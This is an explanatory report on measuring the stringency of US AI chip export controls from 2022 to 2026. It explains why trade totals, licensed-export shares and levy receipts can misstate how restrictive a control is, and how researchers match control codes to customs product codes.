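# Measuring the stringency of AI chip and compute export controls with trade statistics

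## What chip export controls restrict, and what "stringency" means

Export controls are government rules about which goods, software and technology may leave a country, and who may receive them. Most governments apply them to weapons and to "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has also applied them to chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, computers containing those chips, and some of the machines that make the chips, chiefly to keep them from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes the controls into the Export Administration Regulations and decides who gets permission to export.

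People often argue about whether the controls are tight or loose by citing whichever figure is at hand, such as a fall in exports to China, a rise in Nvidia's Chinese revenue, or the percentage of trade that needs a licence. These figures are hard to interpret, partly because the people quoting them rarely say what they mean by a strict control. The most useful definition of stringency is how much a control restricts trade that would otherwise happen. Following one chip through the system helps show why that is difficult to observe.

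### How a licence requirement works

US chip controls usually require exporters to apply to BIS for a licence rather than banning exports outright. How strict the controls are depends largely on who needs a licence and how likely BIS is to grant it.

The Commerce Control List sorts goods by their technical properties and gives each an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The October 2022 rule added four codes, according to *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022), a client note from the law firm Hogan Lovells. They are 3A090 for advanced computing chips, 4A090 for computers and components that contain them, 3B090 for chipmaking equipment and 4D090 for related software.

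Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its speed, which US rules measure as total processing performance (TPP). *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026), a legal commentary, gives the formula as twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (the multiply-and-add step that makes up most AI computation), times the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, long the standard chip for training AI models, has a TPP of 15,832.

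Whether an export needs a licence also depends on its destination and buyer. BIS's Country Group D:5 contains the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A 3A090 chip needs a licence if it is going to one of these countries, or to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in one of them or in Macau, even if the company itself is in Kuala Lumpur. The Entity List is a US list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence whatever the general rule for the product. BIS added 140 companies to it on a single day in December 2024, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. End-use controls depend on what the buyer intends to do with the goods, such as manufacturing advanced chips.

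Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. BIS can therefore regulate an Nvidia processor made in Taiwan and sold in Singapore.

If the exporter needs a licence and no standing exception applies, the review policy determines how likely approval is. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS and the other agencies that see the application start from the position that it should be refused. Under "case-by-case review", they look at the facts, and according to CSIS, BIS weighs the end user, the destination and the end use. Loosening the policy should also increase the number of licence applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved one class of chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review,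 forecast 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply when they don't expect a near-certain denial.

That January 2026 rule also treated the same chip differently depending on where it was shipped from and to. An exporter shipping Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, from the United States to a buyer in Shanghai could get case-by-case review if it met a list of conditions. Shipments of the chip to that buyer's subsidiary in Malaysia, or to Shanghai from a warehouse in a third country, faced a presumption of denial. All three shipments needed a licence, so a dataset that records only whether a product needs a licence would show three identical entries.

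### The rules from October 2022 to November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the founding rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, on 7 October 2022. It required licences for advanced chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment, and widened the controls on transactions that serve supercomputers and semiconductor factories. A chip fell under the rule only if it exceeded both a performance limit and a limit on interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with neighbouring chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading products with the interconnect slowed to stay under the limit of 600 gigabytes per second (CSIS, *Where the Chips Fall*). The Dutch government imposed its own licence requirement on chipmaking equipment in June 2023, and Japan announced one for 23 types of equipment the same year.

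The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the test a year after the first rule. It dropped the interconnect limit, kept the existing performance limit and added a limit on performance density, according to a summary in the National Law Review (2023). Density relates a chip's performance to its physical size, and the limit is meant to stop buyers from getting round the rule with many small, efficient chips. The law firm Baker McKenzie also attributes the TPP measure and an exception for some high-end gaming chips to this rule. BIS extended the restrictions to 43 more countries to stop resale into China, and from 17 November 2023 it required a licence for advanced chips going to firms anywhere in the world that are headquartered in China.

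BIS issued the next major rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with countries sorted into tiers. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement officials not to apply it (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

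A month earlier, the same administration had tightened a different control. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a licence to export the H20 to China, a chip whose performance Nvidia had reduced to meet the 2023 limits. BIS can impose a licence requirement by informing a company directly, without publishing a rule, as it did here, so a count of published rules would miss this change.

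The US then loosened its policy on some faster chips. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the government would allow sales to China of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X in exchange for a 25% fee, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security put the licensing part into law on 15 January 2026, making chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second eligible for the case-by-case review described above. The exporter must certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the goods, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. A licence under these terms does not guarantee that any chips are delivered.

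The Bureau of Industry and Security took two more steps in 2026, both concerning Chinese firms outside China. On 31 May, it told exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the headquarters requirement of November 2023 still applied. In November, it issued a rule on remote access, the practice of renting time on chips in someone else's data centre. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as meant to stop firms from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries ("super intelligence" is the administration's current name for AI).

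That rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send covered chips to a data centre that gives companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP in total (about 758 H100s, by the National Law Review's calculation). They also need one to ship any advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is a qualifying American-owned company. BIS justified the choice of countries by "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (quoted from the rule in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. The November rule also formally removed most of the AI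 Diffusion Rule from the regulations, 18 months after BIS dropped its plans to enforce it.

### Coverage, application and how far a rule binds

These changes are hard to rank on a single scale from loose to strict because they were of different kinds. Some altered what the rules cover, others altered how officials handle license applications, and the effect of either on a Chinese buyer depended on what else the buyer could get. It therefore makes sense to treat stringency as having three parts: coverage, application, and how much the rules constrain buyers.

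Coverage is the set of products, places, buyers and uses for which an exporter needs a licence. Much of it can be read directly from the regulations, but some of it is disputed. Before November 2026, BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). BIS now takes the position that its 2023 requirement, which concerned chips "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters, already covered chips in a foreign data centre whose main user is such an entity. The National Law Review article treats this as a retroactive prohibition, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable. Large-scale renting by Chinese firms therefore came under control in either 2023 or 2026, depending on whose reading one accepts, and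 anyone building an index of coverage over time has to pick a date. The new rule does not cover renting chips inside the United States, because those chips have not been exported.

Application is how officials administer the rules: the review policy, the conditions on a licence, the time it takes to get one, and whether anyone pursues violations. The January 2026 rule changed application but not coverage. Exporting an H200 to China required a licence on both 14 and 16 January, but the chance of getting one had changed.

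The effect of a control depends on whether buyers want the product and what else they can get. A licence requirement for a product that nobody in China wants restricts no trade, however strictly BIS enforces it, and a licence refusal matters less if there is a good substitute. The 2022 controls are the standard example. They stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to China without a licence, but it could still sell the H800, and BIS later judged that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" (quoted by CSIS). During the year the H800 was available, the restriction on the H100 hurt Chinese developers much less than losing all advanced chips would have. Rented computing and good enough domestic chips weaken controls in the same way.

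The AI Diffusion Rule is the clearest case of a control whose coverage and application differ. It was in the regulations from January 2025 to November 2026 and was one of the widest chip controls any government had issued, but according to BIS, nobody enforced it during that time. It therefore counts as a large tightening on a measure of coverage and as no tightening on a measure of application.

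The Diffusion Rule may have weakened the existing controls through an accident of drafting. According to May 2026 guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the 2023 headquarters requirement was a separate provision until the Diffusion Rule moved it, for the most advanced chips, into the section containing the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, the older requirement was part of the text it was setting aside. BIS maintains that the requirement applied throughout, but some exporters were evidently unsure, since they were still asking about it a year later.

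Some Chinese AI companies bought advanced chips that year through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to South China Morning Post reporting relayed by Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole*. One source put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands, while NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* calls the volume unclear. The guidance that closed this route allowed data centres, until further notice, to keep using chips they had already installed.

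### Why effectiveness is a separate question

Effectiveness is whether a control achieves its purpose, in this case slowing Chinese progress in AI and military technology. Even a strict control can fail to do this. CSIS notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained a leading model, released in May 2024, on Nvidia A100 chips it had stockpiled before the October 2022 rule. A stricter rule could not have stopped DeepSeek from using chips it already had. A lax control can also appear effective if a rival slows down for reasons unrelated to chips.

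Confusing the two leads to bad inferences in both directions, and the unenforced rule is the clearest example. Suppose Chinese firms did build large clusters in Southeast Asia between May 2025 and May 2026. That would be very weak evidence that controls based on a company's headquarters do not work, because exporters had reason to think that BIS was not applying the control. We need to know how stringent a control was before we can use its results to judge whether it works.

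The same applies to assessments of the whole policy. CSIS's observation that China's AI industry stayed competitive despite the controls is a finding about effectiveness. Loose limits in 2022, early stockpiling, ingenious engineering, or some mixture could explain it, and each would call for a different response from the US government. Tightening the rules further would help with loose limits but not with early stockpiling.

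### Who wants to measure stringency

Legislators want to know whether the executive branch is doing what it claims. On the day BIS filed the remote-access rule, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, praised it for "closing dangerous export control loopholes China has been exploiting for years" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He was judging the rule's coverage, since BIS had not yet received any applications under it. The regulations provide for case-by-case review of these applications, and if BIS approves most of them, the loophole will remain largely open in practice.

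To estimate how the controls affected trade, economists compare exports of controlled and uncontrolled goods before and after a rule, so they need to specify which goods came under control and when. The simplest method is a yes-or-no variable for whether a product needed a licence for a given country in a given month. Anyone can check this variable, but it would miss the January 2026 rule, because the H200 needed a licence both before and after. Another approach expresses a control as an export-tax equivalent, the export tax that would have cut trade by the same amount. This measures how much the control reduced trade, as well as when it applied, and in principle allows a chip control to be compared with an ordinary tariff.

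Forecasters of Chinese computing power care more about what China can get than about the legal category, and some of them work from the performance limits. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between the chips that US rules control and those they leave uncontrolled, and finds that recent policy changes could shrink it from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. A yes-or-no measure of the same policy would show no change. The smaller gap is roughly an upper bound on what China gained, because chips in the H200's class still need a licence. The gap closes only to the extent that BIS grants licences and Chinese companies place orders, and the limit of half the American sales volume caps the quantity regardless of performance.

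## Why trade totals and ratios can move the wrong way

Trade statistics record only the trade that took place, so the value of chips exported to China in a month, or the percentage of those exports that needed a licence, leaves out the sales that a strict control stops. Economists faced this problem long before AI chip controls, when they tried to summarise a country's tariffs in a single number. Most of what they learned applies to export controls too.

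### Average tariffs and prohibitive tariffs

The usual summary of a country's tariffs is the average rate, which is the duties collected divided by the value of imports. It is easy to calculate and works well enough when tariffs are low. But each good's weight in the average is its share of imports, so a tariff counts for less as it drives buyers away. James Anderson and Peter Neary pointed out in *A new approach to evaluating trade policy* (1992) that a prohibitive tariff, one so high that nobody imports the good, would usually lower the average, because the good's weight would fall to zero.

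Suppose a country would import $100 billion each of goods A and B without tariffs, and each percentage point of tariff on a good cuts its imports by $1 billion. The tariff on A stays at 5%, while the government gradually raises the tariff on B.

| Tariff on B | Total imports ($bn) | Average tariff (duties ÷ imports) | Uniform tariff with the same total imports | Uniform tariff with the same welfare loss |
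|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 195 | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 185 | 7.4% | 7.5% | 7.9% |
| 50% | 145 | 20.5% | 27.5% | 35.5% |
| 100% | 95 | 5.0% | 52.5% | 70.8% |

The average tariff peaks at about 21%, then drops to 5% when the tariff on B reaches 100% and imports of B stop. The average alone would make the country look more open at that point than when the tariff on B was 10%.

Real tariffs seldom block all imports, but the same bias appears in milder form. *Tariffs in 2025* (Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal, 2026) calculates that average US duties rose from 2.4% to 9.6% in 2025. Weighting the December 2025 tariffs by 2024 imports gives an average of 12.5%. The difference of almost three points is a composition effect, a change in an average caused by a shift in the mix of goods rather than by a change in the tariff on each good. Americans were importing relatively less of the goods with the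 highest tariffs.

### Trade restrictiveness indices

Anderson and Neary (1994), in *Measuring the Restrictiveness of Trade Policy*, proposed replacing the average with a trade restrictiveness index, defined as the uniform tariff that would have the same effect on welfare as a country's actual pattern of protection. To calculate it, an economist estimates the welfare loss from each restriction compared with free trade, adds up the losses, and finds the single tariff rate on all imports that would produce the same total. The last column of the table shows the index. A prohibitive tariff on B raises it to 70.8%, because consumers lose everything they gained from importing B.

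The index can also include quotas, which matter more than tariffs for export controls. If a country uses only quotas, the index is the uniform percentage cut in all permitted import volumes that would do the same damage as the actual quotas.

Horwich (2026) explains in *New measure*, for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, that the loss from a tariff grows with the square of the rate, so a 10% tariff causes four times the loss of a 5% tariff. The index is therefore well above the average tariff when rates are uneven. If half of a country's imports enter free and the other half are taxed at 40%, the average is 20% but the index is about 28%, assuming buyers are equally sensitive to price in both halves. Waugh (2026), in *How Restrictive is U.S. Trade Policy?*, puts the index for the United States at 23% in October 2025, against an average tariff of 11%. The gap is especially large for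 Canada and Mexico, because most of their goods are exempt under a trade agreement while cars are taxed at 25% and steel and aluminium at 50%.

Waugh calculates the index from monthly customs data, which makes it quick to update but may bring back part of the original problem. If buyers stop importing a good, no duty is collected on it, so that month's data contain neither a tariff rate for the good nor a value to weight it by. The index can account for prohibitive tariffs only if the missing good's weight comes from another source, such as earlier trade or a model of demand.

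For export controls, the effect on trade volume is more relevant than the effect on consumers' welfare. In *The mercantilist index of trade policy*, Anderson and Neary (2003) define a volume-based version as the uniform tariff that would produce the same total imports as the actual restrictions. They found that the ordinary average is generally lower than this figure, which is in turn lower than the welfare-based one. The table's last three columns follow the same order.

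Kee, Nicita and Olarreaga (2009), in *Estimating Trade Restrictiveness Indices*, calculated indices of this kind for 78 countries. To include non-tariff barriers, they converted each one into the tariff that would have reduced imports by the same amount. The basic conversion divides the percentage fall in the quantity imported by the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. If a licensing rule cuts imports by 20% and the elasticity is 2, the rule is equivalent to a 10% tariff. Regression studies have applied the same reasoning to exports to estimate the export-tax equivalent of chip controls.

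Converting a drop in trade into an equivalent tariff is least reliable for the strictest controls. Dividing the percentage drop by an elasticity of 2 gives a 50% tariff for a complete ban. Economists more often assume that the elasticity stays constant as the price rises. Under that assumption, a control that halves trade is equivalent to a 41% tariff, one that cuts trade by 90% is equivalent to a 216% tariff, and no finite tariff is equivalent to a ban. Two researchers who agree on how much trade a near-ban prevented can therefore publish very different tariff equivalents.

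All these indices require data and assumptions to estimate what trade would have been without the restrictions. Anderson and Yotov (2025), in *Tariff Reciprocity*, call the import-weighted average "atheoretic and misleading" for ranking countries by protectionism. Their replacement is also a uniform tariff that would produce the same import volume, but they calculate it with a gravity model, which predicts trade between countries from their economic size and the costs of trading between them. This requires data on each country's purchases from its own producers as well as its imports, because buyers who give up on a foreign good often switch to a domestic one.

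Their data divide the economy into 170 industries, too few to separate AI chips from other electronics. They also hold each country's output and spending fixed. That is reasonable for comparing tariffs at one moment, but spending on AI chips has changed so fast that a fixed figure would soon be wrong.

### Coverage ratios and frequency indices

Many studies of non-tariff measures avoid these difficulties by counting how much trade the measures apply to. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, maintains the largest database of such measures, which include licences, quotas, inspections and product standards. UNCTAD's *From non-tariff measures data to impact* (2025) sets out the two standard indicators:

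- The frequency index is the percentage of traded product lines that face at least one measure.
- The coverage ratio is the percentage of trade by value that faces at least one measure. To calculate it, UNCTAD adds up the value of trade in all products with a measure and divides by the value of all trade.

Researchers can calculate both for exports by matching a country's export measures with its export flows.

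The frequency index depends heavily on which products are in the denominator. In an UNCTAD example, a country imports 2,000 of the roughly 5,200 products in the international classification and regulates 1,000 of those imports. Its frequency index is 50% if the denominator includes only the products it imports, and about 20% if it includes all products. UNCTAD normally uses only traded products, so a prohibited product drops out of both the numerator and the denominator. UNCTAD acknowledges that this can hide regulations on products that aren't traded, some of which may be "so restrictive as to preclude trade".

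The coverage ratio has the same weakness, because a product that nobody trades adds nothing to it. UNCTAD usually calculates the ratio with average trade over the previous three years, partly to reduce the number of zeros, but this only delays the effect of a ban. Suppose a government controls a product that makes up $10 billion of $100 billion in exports, licenses every sale for several years, and then bans the product. With three-year averages, the coverage ratio falls from 10% to 6.9% in the first year of the ban, 3.6% in the second and zero in the third. The decline would look like a gradual relaxation, even though the government had tightened the control all at once.

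Composition effects can also come from changes in which countries a dataset covers. The share of imported products facing at least one measure in UNCTAD's data was about 60% in 2012, 72% in 2022 and 92% in 2023. The 2023 figure covers three reporters (the European Union, Botswana and Vanuatu), and the EU dominates it because it imports far more products than the other two. The EU's own figure rose only from 94.7% to 98.6% between 2012 and 2023.

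UNCTAD says the two indicators describe where regulations apply and warns that they do not capture how stringent the requirements are. For export controls, they measure only coverage, the first of the three parts of stringency.

### The licensed share of exports

The most common ratio in arguments about US export controls is licensed exports divided by all exports, a coverage ratio for trade that needs a licence. It is one of a wider family of figures that has no standard name, here called "gross-incidence ratios". These give the share of trade or revenue that formally falls under a control, with no allowance for refused, deterred or diverted trade. Another example is the share of a chip company's revenue that comes from products needing a licence.

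The licensed share depends on three quantities. C is the value of controlled goods that foreign customers would buy if every sale could go ahead, U is the value of uncontrolled exports, and a is the fraction of C that exporters get permission for and ship. Licensed exports are then aC, all exports are U + aC, and the licensed share is:

aC / (U + aC)

When officials refuse more applications, a falls. The licensed share falls too, because its derivative with respect to a, CU / (U + aC)², is positive whenever the country exports both kinds of goods.

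Widening a control moves goods from U into C. If T is the combined value of U and C, the licensed share is aC / (T − (1 − a)C). Its derivative with respect to C is aT / (T − (1 − a)C)², which is positive unless a is zero, so widening a control raises the share. Refusing more applications also tightens the controls, but it lowers the share. A fall in the share could therefore mean that BIS had removed products from control or that it was refusing more applications.

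The fraction a also differs from the approval rate that a licensing office would report. If customers want $10 billion of controlled chips, exporters may apply to sell only $4 billion because they expect to be turned down. If officials approve $3 billion of that, the approval rate is 75%, but a is 0.3. BIS expected more applications when it relaxed its policy on the H200 in January 2026 because the earlier policy had deterred exporters from applying.

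### A worked example

Suppose that before any control, a country exports $100 billion of chips a year to a rival: $10 billion of frontier chips, $20 billion of mid-range chips and $70 billion of other chips. The government then requires a licence for frontier chips. The table shows the effects of different policies and of a 25% levy on licensed sales, assuming for now that the levy does not deter buyers. The last column gives the value of refused sales as a percentage of exports before the control.

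| Policy | Frontier chips sold ($bn) | Total exports ($bn) | Licensed share | Levy receipts ($bn) | Refused sales as share of pre-control exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 10 | 100 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Licence for frontier chips, all approved | 10 | 100 | 10% | 2.5 | 0% |
| Licence for frontier chips, half refused | 5 | 95 | 5.3% | 1.25 | 5% |
| Licence for frontier chips, all refused | 0 | 90 | 0% | 0 | 10% |
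| All refused, other chips grow by half | 0 | 125 | 0% | 0 | 10% |
| Licence for frontier and mid-range chips, all approved | 10 | 100 | 30% | 7.5 | 0% |
| Licence for frontier and mid-range chips, three quarters refused | 2.5 | 77.5 | 9.7% | 1.9 | 22.5% |

The licensed share is 10% when the government approves every application, 5.3% when it refuses half, and zero when it refuses them all. It is also zero when there are no controls. The share is highest, at 30%, when the government requires licences for both frontier and mid-range chips and grants every one. That policy adds some paperwork for exporters but prevents no sales.

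The 10% and 9.7% rows are even harder to tell apart by licensed share, although the policies are very different. In the first, the government licenses frontier chips freely. In the second, it controls three times as much trade and blocks three quarters of it, so the rival loses $22.5 billion of chips.

Total exports fall when the government refuses licences, if nothing else changes. But frontier chips were only a tenth of the trade, and most of the total is chips that the control does not cover. If exports of other chips grow by half, from $70 billion to $105 billion, total exports reach $125 billion, a quarter more than before, despite a complete ban on frontier chips. A commentator could accurately report that chip exports to the rival had reached a record since the ban, but would be wrong to infer that the ban was loose.

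Total exports also depend on how sellers respond to a ban. The manufacturer might design a cut-down version of its frontier chip that needs no licence, as Nvidia did with the H800. If the customers who would have spent $10 billion on frontier chips spend $8 billion on the replacement, total exports are $98 billion even if sales of other chips don't grow. Customers who need a fixed amount of computing power may buy more of the slower chips to make up the difference. If they spend $12 billion, total exports rise from $100 billion to $102 billion, so the control has raised the exporter's sales while making computing power more expensive for the rival.

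The government might then require a licence for the replacement too, as the United States did for the H20 in April 2025. If it approved every application in the $8 billion case, the licensed share would rise from zero to 8.2% with no loss of trade. If it refused them all, the share would be zero, and the rival would have neither chip.

### Levies on chip sales

Governments can also charge for permission to export. The receipts equal the levy rate, r, times licensed sales, aC. They are zero if the government charges nothing, and also if it charges 25% but refuses every licence. Like the licensed share, receipts are therefore the same under free trade and a total ban.

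Receipts also rise when a government starts allowing, for a fee, sales it used to refuse. In the example, moving from a ban on frontier chips to approving all of them with a 25% levy raises receipts from zero to $2.5 billion. The levy burdens exporters compared with free trade, but the policy is much looser than the ban. The 25% fee on H200 sales to China followed a presumption of denial, so any receipts come from sales that the older policy would probably have stopped.

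Raising the levy rate eventually lowers receipts, for the same reason that a high tariff can lower the average tariff. Suppose each percentage point of levy reduces frontier chip sales by 1% of their level without a levy. A 25% levy then raises about $1.9 billion and a 50% levy raises $2.5 billion. A 75% levy also raises about $1.9 billion, but on a third of the sales made under the 25% levy. At 100%, there are no sales and the government collects nothing.

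### What would make an aggregate figure usable

An analyst can get closer to stringency by comparing actual trade with an estimate of what trade would have been without the control, known as a counterfactual. In the case where other chips grow by half, actual exports are $125 billion. If frontier chips would have grown at the same rate, exports without the ban would have been $140 billion, so the ban prevented $15 billion of trade. If frontier chips would have doubled, it prevented $20 billion. The estimate depends on how fast the blocked sales would have grown, which nobody can observe. Researchers usually infer it from exports of similar goods, or of the same goods to countries the control doesn't cover.

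*A new approach to evaluating trade policy* applied the restrictiveness index to Hong Kong's textile and clothing exports to the United States from 1982 to 1988 and found that the quota system had become more restrictive. Anderson and Neary note that the quotas need not have shrunk, because constant or even rising quotas can become more restrictive when an economy is growing. They also calculated a trade-weighted average of tariff equivalents, based on the gap between Hong Kong and US prices. This average moved in the opposite direction from the index for two thirds of the observations.

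The January 2026 limit on H200 shipments to China is half of what the seller has shipped to American customers. The permitted quantity therefore rises with American sales, but if Chinese demand rises faster, the limit prevents more trade than before.

Fixed weights are an easier correction. The last column of the worked example divides refused sales by exports from before the control, so a ban cannot reduce the weight of the goods it stops. This measure correctly rises from 0% when the government approves everything to 5% when it refuses half the frontier chips and 10% when it refuses them all. For the wide control with many refusals, it gives 22.5%, compared with a licensed share of 9.7%. The same correction raises the US tariff average from 9.6% to 12.5%.

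To use fixed weights for chips, the analyst has to know how much trade the controls blocked or deterred, but customs records don't include sales that never happened. The weights also go out of date quickly because a chip launched after the base year has none. An index with 2021 weights would give no weight to any frontier chip launched since.

Narrow product groups remove much of the composition effect. Exports of frontier chips fall from $10 billion to $5 billion to zero as refusals increase, regardless of growth in other chips. But customs codes often combine controlled and uncontrolled chips, which makes narrow groups hard to separate. Narrow groups can also exaggerate a control's effect. If customers spend $8 billion on the manufacturer's replacement chip, exports of frontier chips still fall by 100%, although the manufacturer has lost only a fifth of its $10 billion in sales. The customers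 have lost between a fifth and all of the value of those purchases, depending on how good the replacement is. It therefore helps to look at the narrow group together with its closest substitutes.

A plain total can be good evidence without these corrections when trade in a narrow category stops suddenly. If monthly exports of one type of chip to one country hold steady for two years and fall to almost nothing in the month after a rule takes effect, while exports of the same chip to other countries continue, the rule is by far the most likely cause, because growth in demand or a gradual shift to other products would not normally produce a break at that date.

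A sudden drop in exports after a new control may have two explanations other than the strictness of the rule. Buyers who expect a control often stockpile, so exports surge beforehand and collapse afterwards, and the collapse overstates how much trade the rule is preventing. Comparing average exports over a longer period before and after the rule partly corrects for this. The importing country can also cause a sudden stop, for instance by telling its companies to buy domestic chips. Sales could then be close to zero even if officials in the exporting country were approving every application.

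Zeros in trade or levy data are harder to interpret than positive figures. If a government reports levy receipts from a chip, or customs data show licensed shipments of it, officials must have let some through. A zero could mean there was a ban, no license applications, no demand or no controls.

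## Customs data: controlled chips, product codes and trade routes

Customs offices file each shipment under a product code and publish monthly totals, so the obvious way to test the chip controls is to compare US chip exports to China before and after October 2022. McKinsey's *Exploring export controls*, a chart and short commentary from the consulting firm, does this with data from the US International Trade Commission. The chart adds up US exports to China of integrated circuits, the materials for making them, and chipmaking equipment. The total grew from about $7 billion in 2014 to about $11 billion in 2018 and more than $20 billion in 2021, then fell back and was about $16 billion in 2024. McKinsey concludes that the 2022 controls had "no noticeable impact on market trends after two years".

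A chart in McKinsey's April 2025 article *Restricted* has a heading that says tighter controls have "not reduced chip exports". McKinsey's explanation is that the controls applied to a narrow subset of chips and manufacturing tools. The heading is unqualified, although *Restricted* also warns that information on export controls is generally not linked to the codes in trade statistics.

The 2024 total in the same chart is at least a fifth below the 2021 peak, but that drop can't simply be credited to the October 2022 rule, because something was depressing Chinese purchases of Western chips before the rule existed. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, plots monthly chip exports to China from the United States and the European Union. Both series started falling in the second half of 2021, about a year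 before the main controls, and recovered only from the second half of 2023, while exports to the rest of the world were fairly stable. Settling whether the controls worked would require data on the controlled chips themselves, and US chip export figures contain very few of them.

### Product codes and control codes

A Harmonized System (HS) code classifies a product by type. The first six digits are the same worldwide, and countries add more, so full codes have ten digits in the United States and eight in the European Union. Unlike ECCNs, HS codes don't depend on TPP or performance density, so two processors can share a code even if only one needs a licence for China.

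The US government ran into this problem in January 2026, when it imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, which it also uses to collect its fee on H200s bound for China. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*, a law firm's note, explains that the tariff covers only products that fall under one of three tariff codes and also meet performance specifications in an annex. Importers using those codes must declare whether each product meets the criteria, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. The declaration is needed because the codes alone don't identify an H200.

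Researchers who need to label trade as controlled or uncontrolled often have only product codes to go by. Bonnet and colleagues take their labels from Global Trade Alert, a database that lists trade measures and the six-digit codes they affect. It lists the October 2022 rule as affecting 11 of the 13 chip codes in their data and 5 of the 17 equipment codes. The rule covered a small part of the chip market, but nearly every chip code included some controlled chips. Most of the chips that a study labels as controlled on this basis could therefore still be exported freely to China.

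### Matching ECCNs to HS codes

In *Technological Decoupling Between the U.S. and China*, Deseatnicov, Fukao and colleagues (2024) make the most thorough public attempt to connect the two systems. They tried to identify which of roughly 9,400 ten-digit US export codes contained goods on the Commerce Control List between 2017 and 2021. BIS publishes an alphabetical index of product names and their ECCNs, and the researchers obtained ten editions containing 3,392 names. They also collected 53 editions of the list itself, with 6,611 longer descriptions, and matched the names and descriptions to HS codes in three ways.

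Two experts first matched the names in the index to HS codes by hand, working independently. Some names corresponded exactly to an HS code. For others, the experts consulted outside documents or used common sense to judge what the product was. One name could have several HS codes.

The German export control office, BAFA, publishes its own table matching the same control codes to eight-digit HS codes. Deseatnicov and colleagues matched each German product code to the nearest US ten-digit code. Officials who apply the controls made the German table, but it covered only 1,723 of the 3,392 names.

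The third method used text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent the meaning of a text. If x is the embedding of a control-list entry and y that of an HS product description, the distance between them is:

1 − (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The distance is zero when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as the meanings diverge. The researchers divided each distance by the largest one in the data to put them on a scale from zero to one.

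For example, the experts had linked "crossed-field amplifier tubes" (ECCN 3A001.b.1.b) to five HS codes for various kinds of electron tube. The distances ranged from 0.31 for receiver or amplifier tubes to 0.55 for gas and vapour tubes. Keeping only the closest match drops the other four codes. All trade in each of those four codes then counts as uncontrolled, unless another ECCN is also linked to it.

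Combining the methods gave six sets of "controlled" HS codes. The table shows each set's average share of US exports from 2017 to 2021.

| How the HS codes were chosen | Share of US exports to China | Share of US exports to the world |
|---|---|---|
| All codes matched by hand or through the German table | 40% | 43% |
| German codes, plus hand-matched codes with a distance below 0.7 | 40% | 42% |
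| German codes only | 26% | 21% |
| From the first set, only the closest code to each index name | 25% | 23% |
| Closest of all HS codes to each index name, by embedding alone | 22% | 18% |
| Two closest HS codes to each longer description, by embedding alone | 23% | 18% |

Between 22% and 40% of US exports to China were "controlled", depending on the method. The first two sets are large because the experts included every code that might contain a listed product, about 29% of all HS codes. Controlled goods made up a smaller share of trade with China than of trade with the world under the first two sets, but a larger share under the other four.

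None of the six is clearly right. Deseatnicov and colleagues point out that hand matching on this scale is prone to mistakes, and that the embedding models were not trained on such technical descriptions. They checked a random 200 of their 21,586 hand-made matches to see which of three models best reflected whether the two texts meant the same thing. One model did best in 77 cases, another in 74 and the third in 66, with some ties. This nearly even split compares the models with each other but does not show how often any of them was correct.

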